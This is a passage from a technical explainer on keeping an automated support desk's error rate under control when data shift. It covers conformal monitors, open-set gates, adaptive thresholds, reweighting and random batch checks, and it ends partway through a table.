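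Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. On the saved scores from real streams, this cut the share of sequences that reached the threshold from 63–67% to 3–4%. But when Han and colleagues ran the live monitor this way, 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs still raised an alarm.

Besides overlap, another cause is that forecast errors are often autocorrelated, meaning that a large error tends to follow another large one. When Han and colleagues monitored the forecasting models without any correcting algorithm, all 45 runs still crossed the threshold. When they scored each forecast distance separately, which removes the direct overlap, between 21 and 90 of 90 runs crossed it, depending on the distance.

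The synthetic test without drift (third row) produced false alarms for another reason. The correcting algorithm was still learning how noisy the data were, so its scores rose steadily, and this rise triggered the martingale's alarm. Holding the noise estimate fixed reduced the alarms to between 1 and 3 of 60 runs in the synthetic test, but all 45 runs on the real streams still raised an alarm.

### Does the problem extend beyond forecasting?

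Both studies cover only forecasts of 96 steps, so their alarm counts are weak evidence of how often a monitor would fail elsewhere. Label overlap doesn't arise at a support desk, where each message has its own correct reply. Autocorrelation can still arise there, as in any stream, because customers write in bursts about the same outage and weekend messages differ from weekday ones.

A few near-identical messages can raise a false alarm. Suppose six customers send nearly the same message and each copy gets a p-value of 0.95. With the bet from the table, wealth grows by a factor of 1.675⁶ ≈ 22, which is enough for an alarm if it started at 1. The chance of six p-values of 0.95 or higher would be about one in 64 million if they were independent, but it is one in twenty when the messages are copies.

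Monitoring the error rate doesn't require exchangeability, but it does require the probability of an error to stay within the limit at every step, given everything that has happened so far. After five wrong replies about the same outage, the sixth is likely to be wrong too. The probability of an error then briefly exceeds the limit, so an alarm is technically correct even if the long-run error rate is only 4%.

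Before relying on a monitor, the company can check for the problem by replaying several months of old messages in their original order, counting the alarms, and then repeating the test with the messages shuffled. Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, so at most about 5% of the shuffled runs should raise an alarm. If the original order raises many more, either the data changed during those months or ordinary bursts and weekly cycles are setting off the monitor. Han and Qu similarly recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee report how often the monitor raises alarms on clean data.

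## Can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs before it answers them?

The monitors described so far need a run of messages before they raise an alarm, and the system keeps answering in the meantime. An open-set gate checks each message individually and passes it to staff if it looks unlike the calibration data. The gate can stop a wrong reply to the first message about a new product if it flags that message as unfamiliar.

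### Open-set recognition

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it knows. Open-set recognition adds the option "none of these". According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), Scheirer and co-authors first formalised the problem in 2013. Their definition starts from open space, the region far from any known training example. A function f that recognises a class has a high open space risk if it claims much of this region:

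R_O(f) = (open space that f accepts) / (all space that f accepts).

A good recogniser minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is its error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

A standard support vector machine draws a flat boundary and assigns every input on one side to the same class, however far away the input is. Scheirer and co-authors added a second, parallel boundary, so their classifier assigns only inputs between the two boundaries to the class. The region between them still extends indefinitely in the other directions. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes their next model, in which the probability of belonging to a class falls as an input moves away from the known data. Distance-based gates follow the same principle.

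Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, list the possible errors:

- False acceptance: the system answers an unfamiliar message, usually wrongly.
- False rejection: the gate sends a familiar message to staff, which costs time but doesn't mislead the customer.
- Misidentification: the system accepts a familiar message and picks the wrong reply. The confidence threshold exists to limit this error.

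Erlygin and colleagues also describe false rejections made with high confidence. If a familiar input is badly corrupted, its embedding can be so far from everything known that the model assigns almost all its probability to "unknown". At the desk, a garbled voice transcript could have this effect, so even a confident rejection doesn't prove that customers have a new concern.

### A gate based on distance

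Saeed and colleagues use a gate that measures the distance to the nearest known inputs. At the desk, such a gate would work like this:

1. The company stores the embeddings of several thousand old messages.
2. It takes 750 other old messages and measures how far each one lies from its nearest stored neighbours. These messages must not be in the store, because each would then be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.
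3. It sorts the 750 distances and takes the 95th percentile as the cut-off. With the correction from split conformal prediction, this is the distance at position 714.
4. If a new message lies farther out than the cut-off, the gate passes it to staff.

The gate needs no correct answers, so the company can use any old messages that it considers normal.

### A gate based on a p-value

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate a p-value for each question to a language model, aiming to screen out those that a calibration set can't support. When they calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions from one subject and tested it on another, the share of answers missed by the prediction sets clearly exceeded a 28% limit.

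Their gate uses predictive entropy, which is low when the model would nearly always give the same answer and high when its answers vary. The steps are:

1. Calculate the entropy uᵢ for each of the N calibration questions.
2. Calculate the entropy u for the new question.
3. Count how many calibration questions have an entropy at least as high, and calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u) / (N + 1).

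4. Decline to answer if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose there are N = 750 calibration questions. If 20 of them have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, p is 21/751 = 2.8% and the system declines. If 100 do, p is 13.4% and the system answers. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, p can never be as low as 5%, so the system would never decline.

This is the same rule as the percentile cut-off, although the steps differ. The p-value is at most 5% when the new score is among the 37 highest of all 751, which is also when it exceeds the score at position 714. Given the same scores, both gates would reject the same messages. In practice, they differ because the first gate measures how unusual a message is and the second measures how unsure the model is.

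Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter version that counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set contains the correct answer. They state that both versions are valid p-values, but the usual counting argument covers only the original. The stricter count can only lower p. If the prediction sets missed the correct answers to the 37 calibration questions with the highest entropy, this version would reject almost 10% of familiar questions at the 5% level.

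### What the p-value guarantees

A message that is exchangeable with the calibration messages has a 37/751 (4.9%) chance of landing among the top 37, by the counting argument behind split conformal prediction. The gate therefore rejects at most 5% of familiar messages on average.

The 5% limit on false rejections holds on average over calibration sets, and a gate calibrated on 750 messages usually has a true rate between about 3.5% and 6.5%. The limit is also an average over customers. If 4% of the desk's messages are in Spanish, the gate could reject all of them and still stay within 5% overall. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) presents a gate for language models that needs only familiar data, and lists uneven false rejections across groups of users or topics as a risk.

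The guarantee doesn't cover the share of unfamiliar messages that the gate catches, which depends on how their scores are distributed. The company doesn't know that distribution in advance. If it is the same as the distribution for familiar messages, the gate catches 5% of unfamiliar ones. In general, the gate catches at most 5% + d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. To catch 90%, it needs a score for which d is at least 0.85.

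A high p-value isn't evidence that an answer is correct either, because a question can have ordinary entropy and still get a wrong answer. So after a shift, the p-value alone can't support Wang and colleagues' claim that prediction sets have their usual coverage for the questions left once the gate has removed the outliers.

### The gate at the support desk

Suppose the company places a gate after the confidence threshold, where it checks the 5,000 messages a day that the system would otherwise answer. A new product then changes a third of these messages to an unfamiliar kind, which the model answers wrongly 80% of the time. The error rate on the rest stays at 5%. Without a gate, the overall error rate would be

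2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 80% = 30%.

Now suppose the gate rejects 5% of familiar and 90% of unfamiliar messages. These are the daily numbers, rounded:

| Kind of message | Received | Rejected by the gate | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3,333 | 167 | 3,167 | 158 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,667 | 1,500 | 167 | 133 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,667 | 3,333 | 292 |

The gate prevents about 1,200 wrong answers a day, but 292 of 3,333 answers are still wrong, and that 8.8% error rate is above the 5% limit. Answers to unfamiliar messages make up only a twentieth of the total but nearly half of the errors. If the desk's error rate on familiar messages were 4%, the gate would have to catch at least 97.5% of the unfamiliar ones to stay within the limit. If that error rate were exactly 5%, the gate would have to catch all of them.

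The gate also creates extra work before any shift occurs, because it sends 250 familiar messages a day to staff. If the model would have answered all of these correctly, removing them would raise the selective risk from 5% to 5.26%. The company should therefore certify its confidence threshold with the gate in place.

The rejections are useful as a signal too. The gate normally rejects 5% of what it checks, and after the change it rejects

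2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 90% = 33.3%.

CUSUM can monitor this rate without labels. A rejection scores ln(0.333/0.05) = +1.90 and an acceptance scores ln(0.667/0.95) = −0.35. The divergence is

D = 0.333 × 1.897 − 0.667 × 0.354 = 0.396,

so with one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the delay is 9.21/0.396, or about 23 messages.

However, 10,000 observations take 100 days when staff label 100 answers a day, and only two days when the gate checks 5,000 messages a day. To keep false alarms 100 days apart, the company needs γ = 500,000, which raises the delay to about 33 messages, still less than ten minutes. The system sends about 22 answers in that time, two of them wrong, compared with 427 wrong answers when the company relies on a 2% check by staff.

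CUSUM also needs the gate's real rejection rate in normal periods. If the company assumes 5% but the gate rejects 6.5%, false alarms will come several times as often as planned. The company can avoid this by first counting rejections for a few weeks.

### Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones

A catch rate of 90% is optimistic when the new messages resemble old ones. For example, if the company starts selling subscriptions, requests to cancel a subscription will read much like requests to cancel an order.

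Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained image classifiers on some classes of birds, aircraft and everyday objects, then tested whether gates rejected images from the other classes. They focused on unfamiliar images that the classifier assigned to a known class with at least 90% confidence, since a system is most likely to act on these without review.

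A system with a better model can accept more unfamiliar inputs. On the aircraft images, Chen and colleagues replaced an older image encoder, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2. With a gate based on the highest probability, the system accepted and correctly classified 50% of familiar aircraft, up from 10%. But it also accepted 87% of the unfamiliar aircraft that it classified confidently, up from 48%.

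The paper's own method, EGUR-A, tests whether there is enough evidence that the image belongs to the predicted class in particular. It checks whether the image is close to training examples of that class, whether it is clearly closer to them than to examples of other classes, whether its neighbours mostly belong to that class, and whether it is nearer to the class average than to any other average. It uses only the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. EGUR-A then combines this result with a measure of how far the image's features lie outside the directions in which familiar images vary.

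Chen and colleagues compared the methods at equal rates of false rejection. ViM, the strongest alternative, relies on a measure similar to EGUR-A's second one. The last three columns show the share of confidently classified unfamiliar images that each method accepted:

| Images | Familiar images rejected | Highest probability | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
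| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| Everyday objects | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A did best on all three datasets, but its lead over ViM was small on two of them. When Chen and colleagues counted all unfamiliar images, including those with low confidence, ViM accepted slightly fewer of them on the aircraft and everyday objects. To reduce false acceptance to 7% on the aircraft, EGUR-A had to reject 70% of the familiar images, whereas the gate at the desk rejects 5% of familiar messages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no such check can detect unfamiliar inputs whose features fully overlap with those of a known class.

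### Gates for requests to language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gates on text. Their method, *SCOPE*, checks whether a request is within a service's scope before the language model generates a reply. It is unrelated to the method of the same name for comparing two answers.

A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer produces its own embedding. SCOPE trains a linear classifier on each layer's embeddings to separate familiar requests from examples of unfamiliar ones, then keeps the layer that separates them best. Like the gates above, it sets the cut-off using only familiar requests. Li and colleagues also tried other scores on the chosen layer, including the distance to the nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average familiar input relative to how much familiar inputs normally vary.

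The table shows the average share of test inputs that each gate rejected:

| Familiar inputs | Test inputs | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text from a translation dataset | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 67% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking question | 39 other kinds of banking question | 4% | 9% | 18% |
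| 38 kinds of banking question | The same kinds, reworded | 13% | 73% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The gates worked well when the subject changed completely. But when customers of the same bank asked different kinds of question, the case closest to the support desk, the linear classifier rejected those questions no more often than familiar ones.

The paper's results for this case are not entirely consistent. In another comparison, on Llama-2-7B, the linear classifier ranked a random unfamiliar banking question as more unusual than a random familiar one 96% of the time. The corresponding figure behind the table is 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The set-ups evidently differ, perhaps in the unfamiliar examples on which Li and colleagues trained the classifier.

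In the third row, the nearest-neighbour gate caught none of the unfamiliar inputs, although it ranked them as more unusual than familiar ones 80% of the time. This can happen if every unfamiliar input lies at the 80th percentile of familiar distances. Each is then farther out than 80% of familiar inputs, but none reaches a cut-off at the 95th percentile. A good ranking score therefore doesn't show that a gate works at the cut-off a company would use.

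The opposite failure occurred with the reworded questions. The Mahalanobis gate rejected all of them, even though another language model had rewritten them without changing what the customers wanted. If many customers at the desk started using an AI assistant to write their messages, a gate like this would send those messages to staff even when the system could have answered them correctly.

With the lower catch rates from these experiments, the desk's gate would do much less. This table repeats the earlier calculation with false alarms 100 days apart and a CUSUM tuned to each new rejection rate:

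| Unfamiliar messages caught | Error rate among answers | Rejection rate | Messages before the alarm | Wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.8% | 33.3% | 33 | 2 |
| 40% | 23.0% | 16.7% | 143 | 27 |
| 18% | 27.6% | 9.3% | 824 | 206 |
| 4% | 30.2% | 4.7% | No alarm except by chance | No limit |

A gate that rejects only 18% of the new messages hardly reduces the error rate, but the rise in rejections still reveals the change within about four hours. If the gate rejects only 4% of them, the rejection rate falls slightly, because the gate was rejecting a larger share of the old messages.

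Li and colleagues also monitor rejections, using a test martingale that grows with each rejection and shrinks with each acceptance. On the banking questions, this martingale raised an alarm in 76% of streams with the Mahalanobis gate and in 1% with the linear classifier. With the Mahalanobis gate, it also raised an alarm in every stream of reworded questions.

Each of these streams contained only one kind of input throughout, so they don't show how long the martingale would take to raise an alarm after a quiet period. The martingale's limit on false alarms holds only if the gate's true false-rejection rate is no higher than planned. For a single calibration set, the true rate can easily be somewhat higher.

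### Cut-offs that don't carry over

A company that wants to limit false acceptance directly has to set the cut-off using unfamiliar inputs. It could collect messages on topics outside its service and choose a cut-off that lets through only 1% of them. But that rate holds only for unfamiliar messages that resemble the ones it collected.

In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026) tested how well such a cut-off works on animals that weren't used to set it. Their system identifies cattle by the pattern on their muzzles and should reject any animal that isn't registered. They used 4,643 photographs of 249 animals from one herd. In each of five rounds, they registered about 124 animals and used 50 unregistered ones to set the cut-off so that the system would accept 1% of those 50 animals' photographs. They then tested the cut-off on 75 other unregistered animals.

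| Model | Registered animals identified, ideal cut-off | False acceptance, cut-off from the 50 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model built for the study | 96.4% | 1.03% |
| MegaDescriptor-L | 98.1% | 2.44% |

The ideal cut-off is chosen on the test animals themselves to give exactly 1% false acceptance, which is impossible in practice. MegaDescriptor-L was the better model with the ideal cut-off, but with the realistic one it accepted more than twice as many unregistered animals as intended.

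The small number of animals probably contributed. Fifty animals with about 19 photographs each give about 950 photographs, so 1% is only nine or ten, and a few animals that resemble registered ones could determine the cut-off. Both groups came from the same herd, so the shift was much milder than a real change would be. BC and colleagues recommend resetting the cut-off with unregistered animals from each farm, but a support desk can't do the equivalent for a product that doesn't exist yet.

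### Familiar inputs with new answers

After the returns policy changes, a gate that rejects unfamiliar messages can't stop the system from giving outdated replies, because the messages haven't changed and the gate rejects no more of them than before.

A distance gate can also miss changes to the answer options. In the SHIFT-JEV experiments, the gate flagged none of the items with changed options, even when every option was wrong.

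### Why distance-based routing changed little

SHIFT-JEV applies the threshold certified on the original tasks to familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, it uses the stricter of that threshold and the one certified on the two additional tasks, instead of rejecting the inputs outright.

This routing barely affected the results. At a 10% error limit, SHIFT-JEV failed the same number of tests with routing as when every input got the threshold from the original tasks. The only difference was at a 20% limit, where routing reduced the smaller model's failures from 14 to 12 of 27 tests.

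The main reason is that the threshold from the additional tasks was often no stricter than the one from the original tasks. At a 5% limit it was never stricter, so flagging an input as unfamiliar changed nothing. At 10% and 20%, it was stricter in only some runs. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well the gate recognised unfamiliar inputs, and none about what would have happened if it had passed them all to a person.

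Distance also predicted errors poorly. Used alone, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one only 54% of the time with the smaller model and 50% with the larger (chance is 50%). An earlier version of SHIFT-JEV included distance in its risk score. Over all three error limits, that version failed 20 tests instead of 16 with the smaller model and 19 instead of 9 with the larger.

Saeed and colleagues explain that this score had learned from the two additional tasks that answers to distant inputs are usually wrong. That was true of the bank requests with 77 possible intents. But the requests with a "none of the above" option were unfamiliar and fairly easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar.

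### Can a gate learn to recognise anything unfamiliar?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this question using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough training data, will with high probability come close to the best possible result. This is difficult here because the result depends on unfamiliar inputs, and the training data contain none.

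This can make learning impossible. Suppose the desk's old messages cover 20 equally common topics, and the gate may reject up to 5% of them. The company launches a product, and the messages about it look exactly like those on one of the old topics, but nobody knows which. A gate that rejected that whole topic would catch every new message. But the old messages are the same in all 20 cases, so the company can't use them to work out which topic to reject. Any gate within the 5% limit catches at most 5% of the new messages on average across the 20 possibilities, however many old messages the company collects.

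*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and uses it to prove several impossibility theorems. The theorems depend on assumptions that may not all hold in practice, and the paper also identifies practical settings in which detection is learnable. The theory therefore rules out a gate that works for every possible change, but not gates that work for particular kinds of change.

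*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. The usual definition, uniform learnability, requires one amount of training data to be enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability allows the amount to depend on the distribution. A gate can then eventually succeed, but the company may not be able to calculate in advance how many old messages it needs, because that can depend on unfamiliar messages it hasn't received yet.

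## Can any guarantee hold while a change is still undetected?

Between a change and the alarm, the desk keeps answering with a threshold calibrated on old messages. A guarantee for each answer in that period would have to hold for every possible change, which is impossible. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a future number. The method has to fix the range before the number arrives. For any finite range, some change would leave all the earlier data unaffected and then almost certainly put the number outside the range. Only an infinite range, which is useless, would be safe against every change.

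The same reasoning applies to the desk. Whichever reply the system chooses, a new policy could make it wrong. A guarantee can therefore hold only if it bounds an average over time, excludes some kinds of change, or requires customers to wait for a check.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the threshold after every labelled answer. It keeps a working level αₜ and builds each prediction set as if αₜ were the permitted share of misses. It then applies the update

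αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s(α − Zₜ),

where α is the real target, s is the step size, and Zₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and s = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower level produces longer sets. At zero or below, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss.

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αₜ₊₁ = α + s(αT − number of misses), at t = T.

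The level can't fall below −s, because misses stop once it reaches zero. It also can't rise more than a step above 1, because the set is then empty and always misses. This limits the gap between the share of misses and the target:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + s) / (sT).

For the values above, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the average may be off by up to about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound holds for any data, including data an opponent chooses.

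Fang gives a tighter limit for errors in the harmful direction. Over the first 1,000 steps of the stream, the share of misses can exceed the target by at most 2.1 points. But a jump usually comes later, when an easy period may already have raised the level. Over an arbitrary stretch of 1,000 steps, the excess can be about 20 points. If the level has risen to 1, more than 220 misses in a row can follow before the level reaches zero, without violating the long-run bound.

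A more typical burst is shorter. Suppose a jump triples the miss rate at every level, so the level must fall from 10% to 3.3%. Each miss above the target share lowers the level by 0.005, so the correction takes about 13 excess misses. If staff label only 2% of answers, those 13 correspond to roughly 670 excess misses among all answers. A larger step would shorten the burst, but with a step of s = 0.05, three misses in a row would take the level from 10% to below zero, and the next set would contain every reply.

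A correct average can also hide long failures. If the desk made no errors for 25 days and then sent 7,500 wrong replies over five days, an error rate of 30%, its average over the 30 days would still be exactly 5%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) give an extreme case in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. A method could issue a set containing every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Its coverage would average 90%, but its sets would contain no information.

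Adjusting a threshold helps only if some value of it keeps errors within the limit. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, studied power grids, whose operators need to know whether the failure of any one line would overload another. Simulating every failure takes too long, so operators skip the simulation for failures that a quick estimate suggests are harmless. Skipping a dangerous failure corresponds to sending a wrong answer. On a network called PEGASE under heavy load, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a set of failures that all caused one. At most 15% of the skipped failures were supposed to be dangerous, but with an adaptive threshold about half were.

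### Resetting on evidence of change

Adaptive conformal inference chooses its threshold from past scores. If a jump makes nearly all new scores higher than the old ones, it alternates between sets that are too short and sets that contain everything, until enough new scores have entered the calibration data. Liang and colleagues avoid this by discarding the old calibration when the misses show that something has changed. Their method, DriftOCP, works as follows:

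1. It divides the stream into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on labelled answers. The scores from each round set the threshold for the next.
2. After every answer, it examines each stretch of the current round that ends with that answer. It takes the difference between the actual and expected number of misses and divides it by the square root of the stretch's length.
3. If any result exceeds a detection limit, it starts again with a round of three answers.

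Examining every stretch keeps a good spell from cancelling out a bad one. After a reset, the first three answers still use the old threshold, and the next thresholds are based on very few scores. With a 10% target, the miss rate can reach 25% for the following nine answers, 20% for the 27 after those, and 14% for the next 81, after which it is at most 11%.

Liang and colleagues measure regret, the absolute gap between actual and target coverage at each step, summed over the whole stream. Coverage above the target at one step therefore can't offset coverage below it at another. For T labelled answers and N change points, the regret of DriftOCP grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can guarantee a lower order of growth, so resetting shortens the bursts but can't eliminate them. Three unknown changes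 roughly double the unavoidable total compared with none.

The theorem doesn't provide a practical detector. Its detection limit is 24√ln(4τ), where τ is the position at which the round begins. In a round that begins at answer 9,841, the limit is about 78. Even if every prediction set then missed the correct answer, the alarm would go off only after about 7,500 labelled answers. A company would need a much lower limit, perhaps one chosen by simulation. The theorem also assumes that the data are independent and that each correct answer arrives before the next input.

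### Averages that stay below the limit at all times

Fang modifies adaptive conformal inference so that the average error never exceeds the target, even early in the stream. Each input adds α to an error budget, and the method keeps a cautious estimate of how much of the budget it has used. It issues a prediction set only if the remaining budget would be enough even if the set were certain to miss. Otherwise, it abstains. With a 5% target and δ = 5%, it abstains for roughly the first 80 to 310 inputs, depending on the formula for the estimate.

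In return, the average miss probability since the start stays at or below 5% at every moment, with 95% probability and under any kind of change. Fang also gives a version that averages over a window of recent inputs. If the window has a fixed length, the margin for statistical error eventually exceeds the budget, and the method can then issue sets for at most 5% of inputs. Because abstentions count as inputs without a miss, the guarantee would then hold even if every issued set missed, which would be a selective risk of 100%.

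*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds the selective risk itself. Its method, CSA, keeps a separate betting account for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Each correct answer that passes a threshold increases that threshold's account, and each wrong one reduces it. CSA uses the most permissive threshold whose account is large enough, and abstains if there is none. The error rate among all answers so far then stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. This holds at all times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

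But the bound also includes an allowance for drift, which must be at least as large as the actual drift within each epoch (a period of the stream). If a jump exceeds the allowance, the guarantee no longer holds. An account that has grown during a long good stretch also takes time to shrink, so CSA can keep using a bad threshold for a while. Starting a new epoch clears the accounts, but an undetected jump can happen in the middle of an epoch.

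Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on 160 streams in 16 settings, reordering medical exam questions and school maths problems to create shifts. CSA never exceeded the error limit, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 135 streams. But CSA answered nothing in nine of the 16 settings, which contradicts their claim that it stays within the limit and keeps answering in every setting they tested. CSA also relies on an automatic verifier that judges each answer correctly, which a support desk doesn't have.

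### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of inputs changes, the old correct answers remain valid, so the company can reweight its calibration data without new labels, as WATCH does for its second martingale. Tibshirani and colleagues showed that with the correct weights, prediction sets regain their target coverage.

Weighting requires overlap between old and new data. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is a standard measure of how much information remains after weighting. If the share of business customers rises from 10% to 30%, the desk's 750 calibration messages carry as much information as about 520 unweighted ones. If it rises from 2% to 30%, they carry only as much as 150. A new product has no old messages to weight.

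The company also needs time to estimate the weights. It doesn't have to label any messages for this, and at about 260 messages an hour, it receives a few hundred new ones within two hours. But until it knows when the change happened, it may mix old and new messages and underestimate the shift.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this approach on four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, evaluating detection and reweighting separately. The drift monitor compared recent scores with earlier ones in 800 simulated streams. In 86.8% of them, it raised an alarm after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The shifted data consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the earlier data of harmless ones, so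 this shift was easier to detect than a loss of accuracy.

To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish new prompts from old ones by their embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the old and new prompts perfectly. Every old prompt then appeared almost impossible under the new distribution, so all the weights fell to the minimum Leong had set. Because the weights were equal, they had the same effect as no weights, and the system gave no sign of the failure.

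Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions prevented the perfect separation. For a shift over time, this raised coverage by 33 percentage points with the classifier Llama Guard and by 20.5 points with ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the gain for other kinds of shift and describes the method as a heuristic without a guarantee. If the old and new prompts have little in common, compression can't create overlap between them, and the weights depend on whatever similarity remains after compression.

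Another version weights calibration questions by their closeness to each new prompt. On the knowledge test MMLU, this gave more reliable coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. It can work before an alarm because the weights depend only on the new prompt. But it can't help after the returns policy changes, because the closest old messages have the old answers.

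### Margins set in advance

A company can also choose a stricter threshold before any shift occurs, so that its limit holds after any shift in a stated set. For example, the desk might want protection against every shift with a total variation distance of at most 0.02. At an answer rate of 80%, such a shift could raise the selective risk by 2.5 points, so the desk must certify an error rate of 2.5% in normal conditions to stay within 5%. With 600 answered calibration messages and δ = 10%, it can then have at most 9 errors, instead of the 22 allowed when certifying 5%.

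The stricter threshold also lowers the answer rate, which increases the error a shift can add in the worst case. At an answer rate of 50%, the same shift could add 4 points. No margin can cover a large shift. At an answer rate of 80%, even a desk that never made an error could exceed 5% after a shift with a distance just above 0.04, and the jump to 30% is a much larger shift.

A guarantee can allow larger shifts if it covers fewer kinds of shift. Suppose the desk divides its messages into five topics and certifies a 5% limit for each. The overall selective risk is a weighted average of the five, so it stays within 5% for any mix of topics. The limit therefore holds from the first message of a courier strike, without an alarm, as long as the messages within each topic are like the old ones. For all five certificates to hold together with 90% probability, the desk needs at least 77 answered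 messages on each topic, with no errors among them. Staff have to handle any topic the desk can't certify. If that topic makes up a tenth of the answers, the desk automatically answers 500 fewer messages a day.

The more cautious threshold in the SHIFT-JEV experiments was a margin of this kind. It reduced failures but also lowered the answer rate, and its success depended on how well the two extra tasks it was based on represented the real shifts.

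A safety margin chosen by rule of thumb may not reduce errors. After a change in how the PEGASE network was run, 33.5% of the failures that the quick estimate classified as harmless were dangerous. When Manoharan added a 10% safety margin to the estimate, the figure was 33.6%. The margin was too small to exclude dangerous failures whose estimates were far below the limit.

### Random checks of the current batch

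Manoharan's own method replaces old calibration data with a random sample of the items that the operator is about to trust. It applies Learn then Test separately to each batch:

1. The quick estimate gives every item in the batch a risk score.
2. The operator draws a random sample, without regard to the correct answers, and checks it in full.
3. The method uses the sampled items in place of calibration data to certify a threshold.
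4. The operator checks every item that fails this threshold and trusts the others.

Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of the items that pass the threshold are wrong. This holds for any batch, however good or bad the risk score is. The batch and its number of errors are already fixed when the operator draws the sample, so the only randomness is in which items are checked, and the argument doesn't depend on what yesterday's messages looked like. If more than 5% of 5,000 replies are wrong, a random sample of 600 has at most a 10% chance of containing 22 or fewer errors.

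The bound covers checked and unchecked items together. All the errors could be among the unchecked ones, so their error rate can be as high as α/(1 − f), where f is the share of passing items that the operator checked. With α = 5% and 600 checks among 5,000 replies, this is 5.7%.

A poor risk score makes the method expensive but not unsafe, because more items fail the threshold and need a full check. The table shows the share of line failures that three networks had to simulate in full at δ = 10%:

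| Network | Possible failures per batch | Limit 15% | Limit 10% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 173 | 71% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| IEEE 300-bus | about 268 | 25% | 26% | 37% | 100% |
| PEGASE | about 1,750 | 47% | 47% | 53% | 76% |

When a batch is too small to certify the limit, the method checks everything in it. On PEGASE, after the change in how the grid was run, 1.1% of the unchecked failures were dangerous, well within the 15% limit. Simulating the same number of failures, chosen because they looked most severe, gave no certificate, and 6.8% of the unchecked failures were dangerous. With a threshold calibrated on earlier data, 67.1% of them were dangerous.

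### When can a batch wait?

The certificate protects customers only if the desk holds replies until it is issued. An email desk could collect replies for an hour and check some before sending the batch. An hourly batch contains about 208 replies, and at a 5% error limit, the desk can release it if 45 checked replies contain no errors. If the error rate has jumped to 30%, the chance that all 45 are correct is less than one in nine million, so staff would almost certainly take over the batch and almost no wrong replies would go out.

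Hourly batches, however, require 1,080 checks a day instead of 100. At a normal error rate of 3%, a sample of 45 contains no errors only about a quarter of the time, so staff would often take over unnecessarily. A daily batch with 600 checks can pass with up to 22 errors and would do so about 86% of the time, but some customers would wait a whole day.

A live chat can't hold replies for checking, because customers expect them within seconds, so random checks measure the error rate of replies that have already gone out. Using this morning's result to justify this afternoon's replies would again assume that nothing changed in between. An immediate reply can still be checked in time if it takes effect later. If the system approves refunds during the day and the bank pays them overnight, the company can tell customers at once and still stop wrong payments, although it would have to correct what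 it told them.

The checks also have to be correct. Manoharan treats the full simulation as the truth, but staff at the desk who hadn't heard about the new returns policy would approve outdated replies, making the certificate invalid.

### Never using an uncertified source

The router that He and colleagues built for language-model hosts follows a simpler rule. Until a cheap host has passed its check, the router sends customers' queries to a trusted host that costs more and tests the cheaper one separately. The table shows the share of simulated queries that went to a host below the required accuracy:

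| Situation | Full router | Without the trusted fallback | One certificate for all tasks |
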